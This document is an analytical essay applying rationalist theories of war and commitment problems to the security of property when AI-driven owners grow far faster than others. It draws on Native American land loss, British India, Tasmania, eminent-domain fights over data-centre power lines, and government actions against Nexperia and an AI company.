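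The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is wasteful, there should be some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gave two main reasons why sensible leaders may still fail to agree on one.

One reason states go to war instead of settling is secrecy. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance against Russia, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan could not correct them, because Russia would have dismissed a boast, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that secrecy explains some wars poorly. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer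 of what Hitler wanted.

### When striking first pays

Suppose two owners share a territory that yields an income of 1 a year. One has a chance *p* of winning a war this year, and a lower chance *p*′ from next year on. The winner of a war would keep the whole territory for good, but the fighting would permanently destroy a share *c* of its income. Both owners value a payment a year from now at δ times the same payment today, where the discount factor δ is less than 1.

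1. An income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ). If she fights now, she can therefore expect *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − δ).
2. If she waits, the most he can offer her this year is the whole yield, which is 1.
3. From next year he can set terms that make her barely willing to keep the peace. She will accept anything as good as a war, so she gets *p*′(1 − *c*)/(1 − δ), which is worth δ times as much today.
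4. She does better by fighting now if *p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − δ) is more than 1 + δ*p*′(1 − *c*)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, *c* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, war is worth 4 to her and waiting is worth at most 1 + 7.2*p*′. She attacks if *p*′ is below about 0.42, a drop of just over eight percentage points. Each would have 5 instead of 4 if they could split the yield equally for ever, and he would happily promise to do so, but she would be foolish to believe him.

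A landowner's yield is the harvest or rent, and a data centre owner's is the computing that the chips do each year. Land yields forever and survives most fighting, so *c* is small. A declining party starts a preventive war to avoid worse terms later. Such a war is less attractive when the property is chips, because they age quickly and break easily. The table changes one assumption at a time and shows how far the declining party's chance of winning must fall from 50% before she attacks.

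| Assumption | She attacks if next year's chance is below |
|---|---|
| As above | 42% |
| War destroys half the yield instead of a fifth | 33% |
| A payment next year is worth only 80% of one today | 31% |
| The yield shrinks by 30% a year, as ageing chips might | 6% |
| The two share equally what peace saves | 29% |
| She sets the terms, and he gets only what a war would give him | 17% |

The last row is Powell's version of the model, in which the declining side makes the offers. He finds that, in general, peace breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the loss that peace avoids. For very patient owners and *c* = 0.2, that means a drop of more than 25 percentage points. In Fearon's version the rising side sets the terms, and patient owners would fight over almost any drop. The theory therefore explains what causes such wars more clearly than it predicts how large a shift it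 takes to start one.

According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans without invading anyone. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon doubts that this fear alone produced the First World War, though he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

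He also points out that the declining side has its own commitment problem. If she could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, her neighbour would gain nothing by demanding them, and she would have no need to attack now.

In the basic example, a weak owner gains nothing by attacking if her chance of winning today is below 12.5%, even if she will have no chance next year. The parties most likely to start a preventive war are those that are still strong, such as a government that fears losing its lead, while a family with a farm is more likely to be caught in that war than to start it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to such governments and finds a significant risk of war as one of them approaches superintelligence.

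### How fast the balance could move

In the example where the growth-maximising owner's fortune grows 30% a year and his neighbour's grows 5%, his fortune grows about 24% a year relative to hers. If they begin as equals and the odds in a war match the ratio of their fortunes, her chance of winning falls from 50% to about 45% in the first year, which is too small a drop to make her attack.

She would still lose nearly everything, even though nobody fights or breaks a promise. To keep the peace in the first year, he has to let her have about 78% of the territory's yield, because she is giving up her best chance to fight. By the tenth year he only has to give her 26%, and by the twentieth, 4%.

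War becomes worthwhile for the neighbour if the owner's relative strength grows by more than 40% in a year. AI might make such growth possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. If the owner's relative strength grew as quickly, his neighbour's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 9%, low enough to make war worthwhile in every row of the table except the one for ageing chips.

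The METR figure measures speed, not military power. It is based mostly on software tasks, and a model that can handle a job ten times as long does not make an army ten times as strong. Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but that they succeeded at only 25% of the work of writing code to run and serve models.

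The balance of force doesn't move if both sides improve at the same rate. A company seven months behind the leader, with the same doubling time, would always have a time horizon about a quarter as long. But rapid progress makes falling behind more damaging. An owner who loses access to new models for a year falls back by a factor of ten. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate, the models may have improved a hundredfold between the first meeting and the signing, so a small difference in growth rates can ruin the bargain before anyone has agreed to it.

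### Giving ground a little at a time

Land and chips are sources of strength, so giving some up makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both would have preferred to avoid. An owner who sells chips to a rival has a similar worry if the rival can use them to develop weapons.

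In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that the weaker side never fights if each concession shifts the odds only slightly. Suppose two owners each hold half the land, and each one's chance of winning a war equals their share of it. With δ = 0.9, one owner's half would be worth 5 to her if it were secure. She would lose the equivalent of two years' output of the whole territory in a war, so fighting is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her.

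Her rival can then demand 2% of the territory every year, and she will agree each time because she is no worse off than if she fought. After fifteen years she has only 20% left. A war would now cost her as much as she could hope to win, so he demands the rest and gets it. Her expected income over this period is worth 3, the same as if she had fought at the start.

A mountain pass can change this, because whoever takes it gains a large military advantage at once. If war destroys a fifth of the land's value, Powell finds that control of the pass would have to shift the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points to make fighting certain. A data centre that held most of a region's computing power might give whoever seized it a similar advantage.

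Waiting can also shift the odds if attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day does not help them, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate the next day. With *c* = 0.2 and equal forces, no agreement is safe if each side would win more than 62.5% of the time by attacking first. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. European leaders in 1914 strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons.

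Guarding a peaceful border may become so expensive that war looks cheaper. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war once they together spend a larger share of output on arms than a war would destroy. Cheap machine guards would reduce the risk of such a war, but an arms race in them could increase it.

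### Buying and seizing land in North America

The United States acquired most of its territory from people it was steadily overtaking in numbers, wealth and weapons. Its hundreds of treaties with Native American tribes are a good test of whether agreements can survive a shift in power.

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled settlers as choosing between buying land and seizing it, depending on which cost less. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* summarises their findings that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, and that warfare later became the usual way to settle disputes. According to the journalist John Tierney's account of the same work, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties during the next three decades,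 and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making stopped.

Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the standing army that the government built up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted a tribe's land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on the local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Once there was a standing army, they could lobby Washington to send it, and taxpayers across the country shared the cost. Officers also wanted battles because they brought promotion.

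This account is plausible, but much else changed at the same time. Settlers, railways and gold rushes were reaching the Great Plains, where mounted tribes depended on the buffalo. The army may have grown partly because settlers and tribes were already fighting. Even so, the argument is worrying for anyone who expects machines to replace soldiers, because an owner with a robot army puts his own life at even less risk than those settlers did.

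Force also shaped the early purchases. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) studied the treaties' terms and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) builds on Anderson and McChesney's model but treats dealings short of war as coercive too. An Independent Institute essay puts the total paid for Indian lands by the twentieth century at about $800 million. Commonplace's *Johnny Comes Marching Home* describes the purchases, war and diplomacy as parts of a policy of ethnic cleansing.

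The early period fits Fearon's theory well. The population of the United States grew by about 3% a year, which is slow compared with the worked examples. At that pace, the theory predicts few preventive wars and a long series of concessions on worsening terms. There were exceptions, such as the alliance that the Shawnee leader Tecumseh built after an 1809 treaty in which several tribes sold about three million acres. He wanted to stop further sales while the tribes could still fight. He died in battle in 1813, and the alliance collapsed.

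The later wars are harder to explain. If the stronger side stands to lose less by fighting, it can demand a lower price, but the weaker side should still prefer a bad bargain to a war. Fearon makes this point about attackers' losses in general. Something else must have prevented a bargain, and the government's inability to keep its word is a strong candidate.

In the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, miners arrived in large numbers, and Congress took the hills in 1877. A tribe that expected the United States to break a treaty this way had little reason to sign one. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of more than $100 million with interest, which they have refused because they want the land.

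### How much the tribes lost

Farrell, Burow and McConnell (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, tried to measure the total loss of tribal land in what is now the contiguous United States. They mapped the historical lands of 380 tribes from the 1500s to the nineteenth century and compared them with the lands that tribes hold today. The work took seven years and drew on tribal, settler and government records, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond ‘Trail of Tears’*.

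Researchers found that Native American tribes had lost 98.9% of their land. Labroots' *Historical land dispossession makes Native Americans more vulnerable to climate change* (2021) reports that more than 42% of the historical tribes have no recognised land, and that the tribes that still have land keep an average of 2.6% of their former area. Forced moves took people an average of 150 miles from home.

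The 98.9% figure counts an area once for each tribe that used it. When the researchers counted each area only once, the loss was 93.9%. They also think that gaps in the records led them to underestimate how much land the tribes once had. Both figures include land that tribes sold under treaties as well as land that the army seized, so they do not show how much the United States took by force. But the total matters most to an owner who wants to know whether agreements protected the land, because after hundreds of treaties the tribes had only a few per cent of it left.

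### What conquerors left in place

Assadi argues that the strong respect property as a focal point, and he thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors usually take. His best example is British India, where some royal families kept their estates until 1948. In the AXRP interview, he adds that the Spanish made the Aztec royal family nobles because this made Mexico easier to run.

Historians of India would broadly agree with him about the princes. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princely states still made up about two fifths of the subcontinent's territory and a quarter of its population. But between 1848 and 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, had annexed Satara, Nagpur, Jhansi and Awadh, even though Awadh's rulers had been British allies for generations. For the first three, he relied on a rule that a state passed to the East India Company if its prince died without a natural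 heir.

A large revolt followed in 1857, and Awadh and Jhansi were among its centres. The next year the governor-general, Lord Canning, declared the land of almost every landlord in Awadh confiscated, then returned most of it to those who submitted. Queen Victoria promised the princes that Britain would take no more of their territory. Britain largely kept the promise because it had learned that loyal princes and landlords were useful.

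This supports Assadi's view that those who break the rule lose a lot by it. It also shows that the princes' security depended on Britain's need for others to collect taxes and keep order, because it ruled India with few of its own people. The Mongols had spared the farmers of northern China for a similar reason. An owner whose AIs could collect taxes and keep order would not need other people to do it.

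Those who kept an estate could still lose part of it. In 1853 Hyderabad, the largest princely state and one of Assadi's examples, had to hand the administration of Berar, its cotton-growing province, to the British to pay for troops that they had pressed it to maintain.

### Jefferson, Jackson and the Cherokee

Assadi accepts that the United States took far more from the tribes than most conquerors take, but he doubts that this was in its interest. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to replace hunting with modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could part with the rest. Andrew Jackson instead broke the government's agreements and drove them out. Assadi thinks Jackson did this out of racism and because he lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He also thinks the betrayal made later Indian wars worse, because other tribes stopped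 trusting American promises.

Assadi, who says he is no expert on the period, describes Jefferson's policy as one of "semi-coerced" sales. The record suggests it was more coercive than that term implies. In 1803 Jefferson wrote privately to the governor of the Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, since they would then sell land to pay it off. He added that if any tribe took up arms, the government should seize its whole country and drive it across the Mississippi. A year earlier his administration had promised Georgia to end Indian claims to land within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Jackson's policy was harsher, but it grew partly out of Jefferson's.

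The Cherokee did nearly everything Jefferson had asked of them. They farmed, and some owned plantations and slaves. They wrote a constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper. When Georgia claimed their land, they went to court, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government did nothing to stop Georgia, which was already giving the land away to its citizens by lottery.

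In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without the authority of their government, signed a treaty that sold the whole territory for $5 million. The principal chief, John Ross, protested with a petition bearing thousands of names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. A count of treaties and battles would include this as a treaty, even though soldiers enforced it in 1838 by rounding up about 16,000 people and sending them west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

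Assadi has a point about the cost, since the Seminole of Florida fought removal for seven years in a war that cost the United States at least $30 million. But the people who gained from Cherokee land did not pay most of that cost, and cotton planting boomed across the South. White owners could see that they were not next, so they did not generally fear for their property.

### Tasmania

Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything from a people served the takers' interests. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says its people lost many of their technologies. When Europeans arrived, there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. After a scattered colonial war, the colonists moved the surviving Tasmanians to a penal colony, where most of them died.

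The outline is right, but historians would dispute several parts of it. The Tasmanians were modern humans, so Assadi's comparison with people of half a million years ago is badly wrong. Some of the skills he thinks they lost are in doubt, as he partly acknowledges. They also did not die out, and thousands of Tasmanians today trace their descent to them, many through women who lived with sealers in the Bass Strait.

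His claim that negotiation was impossible matters most here. George Arthur, the lieutenant-governor who fought the war, later called the lack of a treaty at the start of the colony "a fatal error". Between 1830 and 1834 his agent George Augustus Robinson travelled among the remaining bands and persuaded most of them to leave. The colonial government settled about 200 people on Flinders Island, and by 1847 only 47 remained there to be taken back to Tasmania. In 1846 a group on the island had petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had made an agreement with Arthur through Robinson and had kept their side of it.

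If the petitioners were right, Tasmania was another case of a promise that the stronger side had no reason to keep. The balance of force had also shifted quickly. The colony's population grew from roughly 5,000 in 1820 to more than 20,000 in 1830, as settlers took over the hunting grounds for sheep, and the worst fighting came in the second half of the 1820s. The settlers had convict labour and did not need the Tasmanians to work for them.

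### Whether conquest is a fair comparison

Assadi mainly replies that the two sides in these cases did not start out in the same system of property. British settlers and Tasmanians shared no courts, money or contracts, whereas human-centred and growth-maximising owners share all three. He expects this shared system to survive if the gap between the owners opens gradually.

Fearon's theory is about countries with no authority above them, whereas a state that is stronger than both owners can solve the commitment problem by punishing whoever breaks the agreement. Unlike the Cherokee, most human-centred owners are also citizens who can vote, and for now they are the majority. Georgia did not even let Cherokee witnesses testify against white people in court.

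But a shared legal order gives less protection than Assadi suggests if the balance of force inside it is shifting. Powell finds the same problem in coups, civil wars and ordinary politics, because one legislature usually cannot bind the next. When India's princes merged their states into the new republic, its constitution guaranteed them annual payments. By 1971 they had been inside the same legal order as everyone else for two decades, but they had little power left, and Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments.

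The United States, like Mexico under Díaz, protected the property of some owners but not others. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) criticises standard accounts of American growth for crediting abundant land and secure private property without explaining how the land became available. Settlers held secure titles to land that the government had recently promised to Indigenous nations.

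The Cherokee case is probably the closest to what human-centred owners should fear. By the 1830s the Cherokee lived partly inside American law, and they had treaties, farms and a favourable ruling from the Supreme Court. They lost their land because the only party strong enough to enforce the ruling sided with the people who wanted the land. A landowner whose neighbour is growing at 30% a year can rely on the courts as long as the government that enforces their rulings is stronger than the neighbour and does not depend on him.

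## How owners lose holdings by lawful means

An honest court can also order an owner to give up land. In the United States, governments can force owners to sell their property, a power called eminent domain, and states often let private utilities do the same. In 2026, several utilities used eminent domain, or seemed ready to use it, to get land for power lines that would partly or mainly serve AI data centres.

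### What counts as public use

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a government to take private property only for "public use" and only with "just compensation". The leading case on public use began in New London, a struggling city in Connecticut that wanted to redevelop 90 acres beside the drug company Pfizer's new research centre. Most owners sold, but nine refused, including Wilhelmina Dery, who had lived in her house since her birth in 1918. Nobody claimed that their 15 properties were in poor condition, and the city wanted them only because they were in the redevelopment area.

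In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the city. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that "public use" means "public purpose", which can include new jobs and tax revenue. A city still may not take one person's land simply to benefit another, or use a public purpose as a pretext for doing so. But Stevens thought it hard to accuse New London of favouritism, because when the city adopted its plan, it did not know which companies would end up with the land. Justice O'Connor warned in her dissent that the beneficiaries of such takings would tend to be those with political influence, including large companies.

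The redevelopment never happened, and Pfizer eventually left. According to *When can a power company take your land for data center infrastructure?* (Walayat 2026), 45 states then reformed their eminent domain laws, and the supreme courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma have barred takings that give land to a private party purely for economic development. Stevens later called *Kelo* the most unpopular opinion he had written in 34 years on the court. This reaction fits Assadi's view that people defend a rule when they fear being next, since nearly any homeowner could imagine themselves in Dery's position. But the reaction did much less to protect people in the path of a power line, because courts still typically let utilities take land.

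Governments can also use eminent domain against the largest owners. In Hawaii, 72 private owners held about 47% of the land, and in 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the state to make big landlords sell land to the people living on it. A majority of voters could therefore, in principle, break up a growth-maximising owner's estates by the same legal method that power companies use to run lines across farms.

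### Power lines for data centres

Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, plans more than 1,000 miles of new lines. One line will require more than 300 parcels of land, and data centres account for 70–80% of its power, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home*. Hong (2026) reports in *‘My childhood home is being taken’* that nearly 30 homeowners are in the way.

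Most of these disputes concern easements. The utility pays for the right to use part of somebody's land for a particular purpose, and the owner keeps the title. AJC's *The data center boom is transforming Georgia* (2026) describes a couple with two acres south-west of Atlanta. Georgia Power wants an easement over about a third of their land, including the woods behind the house, which were the reason they bought the property.

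The utility told AJC that it uses eminent domain in less than 1% of its land deals and often pays well above the market price. But the power also affects the other deals, because an owner who knows that the utility can force a sale has little reason to hold out. The family that CBS News interviewed sold under threat of a taking and called it theft.

In Louisiana, the utility Entergy sued in October 2026 for easements over 14 tracts of land whose owners had rejected its offers. It wants to build a nearly 58-mile power line, partly to supply a planned Meta data centre. WWNO's *Entergy says Meta power lines serve ‘public purpose’ in Lincoln Parish* (2026) reports that the owners would not be allowed to build houses, barns, ponds or wells on the easements if these might interfere with the line. Entergy also wants the owners to pay its costs in the case.

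Whether a power line for a data centre counts as public use depends on who else has the right to use it. In South Dakota, two utilities wanted to build a 163-mile power line that would cross the Parks family's land. Chief Justice Gilbertson (2017), in *Montana-Dakota Utilities Co. v. Parkshill Farms, LLC*, upheld the taking because utilities must serve everyone at regulated rates and without discrimination. He relied on a 1913 case in which a railway track built for a single quarry counted as public use because the railway could not have denied anyone else an equal right to the track. On this reasoning, a line that serves one data centre would count as public use as long as other customers have the right to connect.

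The Vermont Supreme Court similarly allowed a taking for a power line in *Grice v. Vermont Elec. Power Co., Inc* (2008). The landowner argued that the line might carry power to other states, but Chief Justice Reiber replied that the same grid would bring power into Vermont when needed. He distinguished the case from one in 1871, in which a mill owner with no duty to serve anybody else had tried to flood his neighbours' land for his own benefit. Walayat describes a 1984 decision in which Mississippi's supreme court instead rejected a taking for a line into Louisiana because the line would not have helped any customers in Mississippi. *Pipelines, Electrical Lines, and Little Pink Houses* (2018) argues that courts need a consistent approach to takings that benefit people in other states.

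A data centre inside the state helps the utility's case for taking land. The Louisiana Legislature allows a taking if most of the electricity will go to users in Louisiana, or if the regional grid operator finds the line necessary for reliability. Meta's data centre is a user in Louisiana. But in March 2026 the state's supreme court stopped a port authority from taking land to lease to one private company for its exclusive use, because such a taking has no public purpose (Penzato 2026, *Plaquemines Port Harbor & Terminal District vs. Tuan Nguyen*). A growth-maximising owner would therefore do better to get his sites through a utility that serves the public than to ask a public body for them directly.

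### What owners can contest, and what they get

Thubron writes in *Refuse a data center transmission line on your property* that owners can challenge the public purpose, the need for the taking, the route and the price. Some challenges are much harder than others. In South Dakota, a utility's decision that it needs the land stands unless a court finds fraud, bad faith or an abuse of discretion. The Parks family also lost their objection to permanent easements, although the same line's easements in North Dakota lasted 99 years.

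Owners may have a better chance when they challenge procedure. In September 2026 an Alabama judge temporarily barred Alabama Power from Fenn Church's land, partly because the company had filed its case before Church received its final offer. The judge also noted that the company had set the route without considering local zoning. *A Judge Questioned Alabama Power's Route Across a Shelby County Landowner's Property* (Energy News Beat, 2026) reports that the company's offers had risen from $80,000 to $194,000, but that the power line is going ahead anyway.

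A company may also enter land before it has permission to build. In Maryland, a federal court let a power company survey private property for a 67-mile power line before the state had approved the line, which would help meet demand from data centres in neighbouring Virginia. WMAR-2 News' *Maryland landowners want Supreme Court to weigh in on eminent domain battle* reports that a legal foundation has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the landowners' case.

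The price matters most to an owner who never wanted to sell. In the South Dakota case, the family's appraiser put the loss at $840,000 and the utilities' appraiser put it at $73,097. The jury awarded $95,046, but the supreme court ordered a new trial on compensation because the jury had been inadequately instructed.

Just compensation usually means the market price, which leaves out any extra value a home has to its owner. Suppose a house would sell for $300,000, its owner would not leave for less than $500,000, and a data centre developer would gain $5 million from the site. In a free sale, the price would be between $500,000 and $5 million. If the developer's utility can force a sale at $300,000, the owner is $200,000 worse off by her own reckoning and gets no share of the developer's gain. Courts also generally ignore any rise in value that the project itself causes.

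Compulsory purchase could become a serious problem for human-centred owners as AI makes sites more valuable. Thubron reports that farmers have turned down offers from data centre developers of as much as $15 million in Pennsylvania and $80 million in Wisconsin. An owner who is free to refuse such an offer can keep her farm or sell it and become very rich. Compulsory purchase takes away both options, even if every official follows the rules.

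### States against a chipmaker and an AI company

Governments also overrule much stronger owners. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and consumer electronics, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government said it acted because of serious failures in how Nexperia was run, which it thought could deprive Europe of important technology (*Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had used the law before, and the order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities and staff for a year.

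A Dutch court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. China responded by temporarily blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers including Honda had to halt some production. In November the Dutch government suspended its order, a move that its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents as a constructive step after talks with China. But the court did not give control back to Wingtech. In February 2026 it ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

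Wingtech still owned Nexperia but gained little from it. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell 94% from a year earlier and that it lost 406 million yuan, or about $60 million. In November the Dutch court allowed the officials it had put in charge of Nexperia to look for investors, and ordered Wingtech not to interfere. Wingtech could face fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech calls the officials' plans "expropriation", while the officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

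China could retaliate because part of the company was in China. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, and Dutch officials say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries. Wingtech held title to the whole group, but each government largely decided what happened to the factories within its reach.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic in a letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

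The government acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic replied that models already on the market had the same weakness. The legal basis was new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the Commerce Department had to treat access to a model as an export, although export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information crossing borders.

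Two weeks later the government let selected partners, including American organisations that run critical infrastructure, use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls at the start of July, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. The government may also have needed Mythos.

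Anthropic's few weeks without its best models were a much smaller loss than Wingtech's, but the state still overruled one of the world's strongest AI companies within a day. Unlike a farmer with a power line over her field, Anthropic had no obvious claim to compensation, because American courts rarely treat a restriction on use as a taking. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that individual decisions like this can build up into a rule without any public process. A Lawfare analysis published in October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, finds that something like this has already happened. OpenAI, for example, had limited the release of a model at the government's request.

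A government that can switch off a leading company's models could restrain a growth-maximising owner, but it could also requisition a power plant from a human-centred owner and let the growth-maximising owner use it.

### Bargaining power after the money is spent

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that foreign investors often lose bargaining power once they have built something they cannot move. A government that wants a copper mine has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. After the company has dug the mine, the government can ask for more. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

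Suppose a company is considering building a $1 billion data centre that would earn $200 million a year after running costs. The company wants a return of 10%, or $100 million a year. Assume nothing wears out.

1. Before the company builds, the government can ask for at most $100 million a year in tax. If it asks for more, the company will invest somewhere else.
2. After the company builds, it compares staying with leaving. If it could recover only $200 million by leaving, it will stay as long as it keeps $20 million a year, so the government can raise the tax to $180 million.
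3. If it could recover $600 million by shipping its chips abroad, it has to keep $60 million a year, and the tax can't go above $140 million.

Landowners are in the weakest position because they cannot move their land. If an owner sells to escape a new tax, buyers will offer less because they would have to pay it too.

Governments can also take the whole investment. Stephen Kobrin, a political scientist, counted 511 acts of forced divestment in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. They affected 1,535 firms, roughly 5% of the foreign-owned firms in developing countries. Most governments took only particular firms or industries. In his later figures, the number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to fewer than 20 a year by the end of the decade.

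If 5% of firms lost their property over 17 years, the average risk was about 0.3% a year. An owner who faced that risk for a century would have about a 74% chance of keeping her property, but the risk varied widely between industries. The later decline offers owners limited reassurance. Kobrin thought governments had become better at taxing and regulating foreign firms, so they no longer had to own them to get what they wanted. Many had already taken the oilfields and mines they wanted most.

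In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. They compared each country with itself at other times, so lasting differences between countries, such as geography, could not explain the results.

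This fits the 1970s, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and Kuwait and Venezuela nationalised their oil industries within the next few years. But high prices affect every country at once, and governments copied one another, so the study has fewer independent tests of the effect of price than its number of countries suggests.

Their theory explains why a government might seize an oilfield even if it will run the field badly. In the data centre example, the government taxes half of the site's earnings. If it seizes the site, earnings will fall by 30% because the government's managers are worse, and the government will lose another $50 million a year because other investors will stay away.

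| Yearly earnings | Fall in earnings after seizure | Government's income if it taxes | Government's income if it seizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 30% | $100 million | $90 million |
| $400 million | 30% | $200 million | $230 million |
| $200 million | 10% | $100 million | $130 million |

When the site earns $200 million a year, the government does better to leave it with the owner. If earnings rise to $400 million, the government does better to seize the site, even though its tax revenue has also doubled. The owner could prevent the seizure by agreeing to a 60% tax, which would raise $240 million a year, but she would still lose much of the increase in earnings.

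AI could move owners down this table in two ways. If it makes sites with power and cooling scarce, their earnings will rise. It could also help governments run what they seize, so that earnings fall by 10% instead of 30%. Seizure would then pay even at the old price. Oil companies once had some protection because few others knew how to run their fields, but an owner gets no such protection from an AI that anyone can hire.

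Growth-maximising owners also build on fixed sites, so the obsolescing bargain applies to them as well. But an owner who keeps planning new data centres still has future investment to offer the government. A human-centred owner who has already put her money into a house, an orchard and a school has less to offer, so the government has less to lose by treating her badly.

### What a dominant taxpayer can ask for

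In 1903 two copper companies in Butte, Montana, were fighting in court over who owned the ore under the town. A local judge, William Clancy, kept ruling for the smaller one. The larger one, Amalgamated Copper, closed nearly all its operations in the state, which put about 15,000 people out of work. It demanded a law that would let it move a case away from a judge it considered biased. The governor called a special session, the legislature passed the law, and the company reopened.

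Amalgamated needed only weeks to get a rule letting people challenge a biased judge, because it employed so many of the state's workers. The rule is sensible, and Clancy probably was biased. But an owner with that kind of influence can get the laws it wants from an elected legislature without seizing the government.

A wealthy litigant can also help choose the judges. A West Virginia jury ordered Massey Energy to pay $50 million for ruining a smaller coal company. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, then spent $3 million to help a challenger win a seat on the state's supreme court. Once elected, the new judge voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the judge should have stood aside. The smaller company got another hearing and lost again.

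Data centres employ few people once they are running, so their influence comes more from taxes than from jobs. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest cluster now supplies more than a third of the county's general revenue. Officials who depend on that money will find it hard to refuse another power line.

AI could make countries depend on a few taxpayers. In the earlier example with growth rates of 5% and 30%, a flat tax on wealth would raise almost 99% of its revenue from the growth-maximising owner after 20 years. If he cannot leave, voters can tax his large fortune and may use the revenue to protect themselves. If he can leave, or can shut down as Amalgamated did, a government that angers him could lose nearly its whole budget. Which of these happens depends largely on how many such taxpayers there are and whether they act together.

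Regulators can change the rules without a legislative vote. Louisiana's utility commission adopted the Lightning Directive, a fast-track procedure that lets utilities skip some of the usual steps. Entergy plans to use it to get approval for seven gas plants and more lines for Meta's data centre. Landowners' groups sued in November 2026, arguing that the commission had given no proper notice and no chance to comment. They fear that approval would help Entergy show in court that it needs their land. Ratepayers would pay at least $470 million towards the infrastructure, according to a 2025 report cited by WWNO.

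Voters still had some power, though, and at least in 2026 a politician who sided with a data centre developer took a political risk. Walayat cites polling in which seven in ten Americans oppose data centres in their own communities. In Coweta County, Georgia, commissioners approved a large data centre campus by three votes to two, and nearly 20 residents sued to reverse the decision. Thubron reports that Missouri voters removed several local officials after the approval of a $6 billion project.

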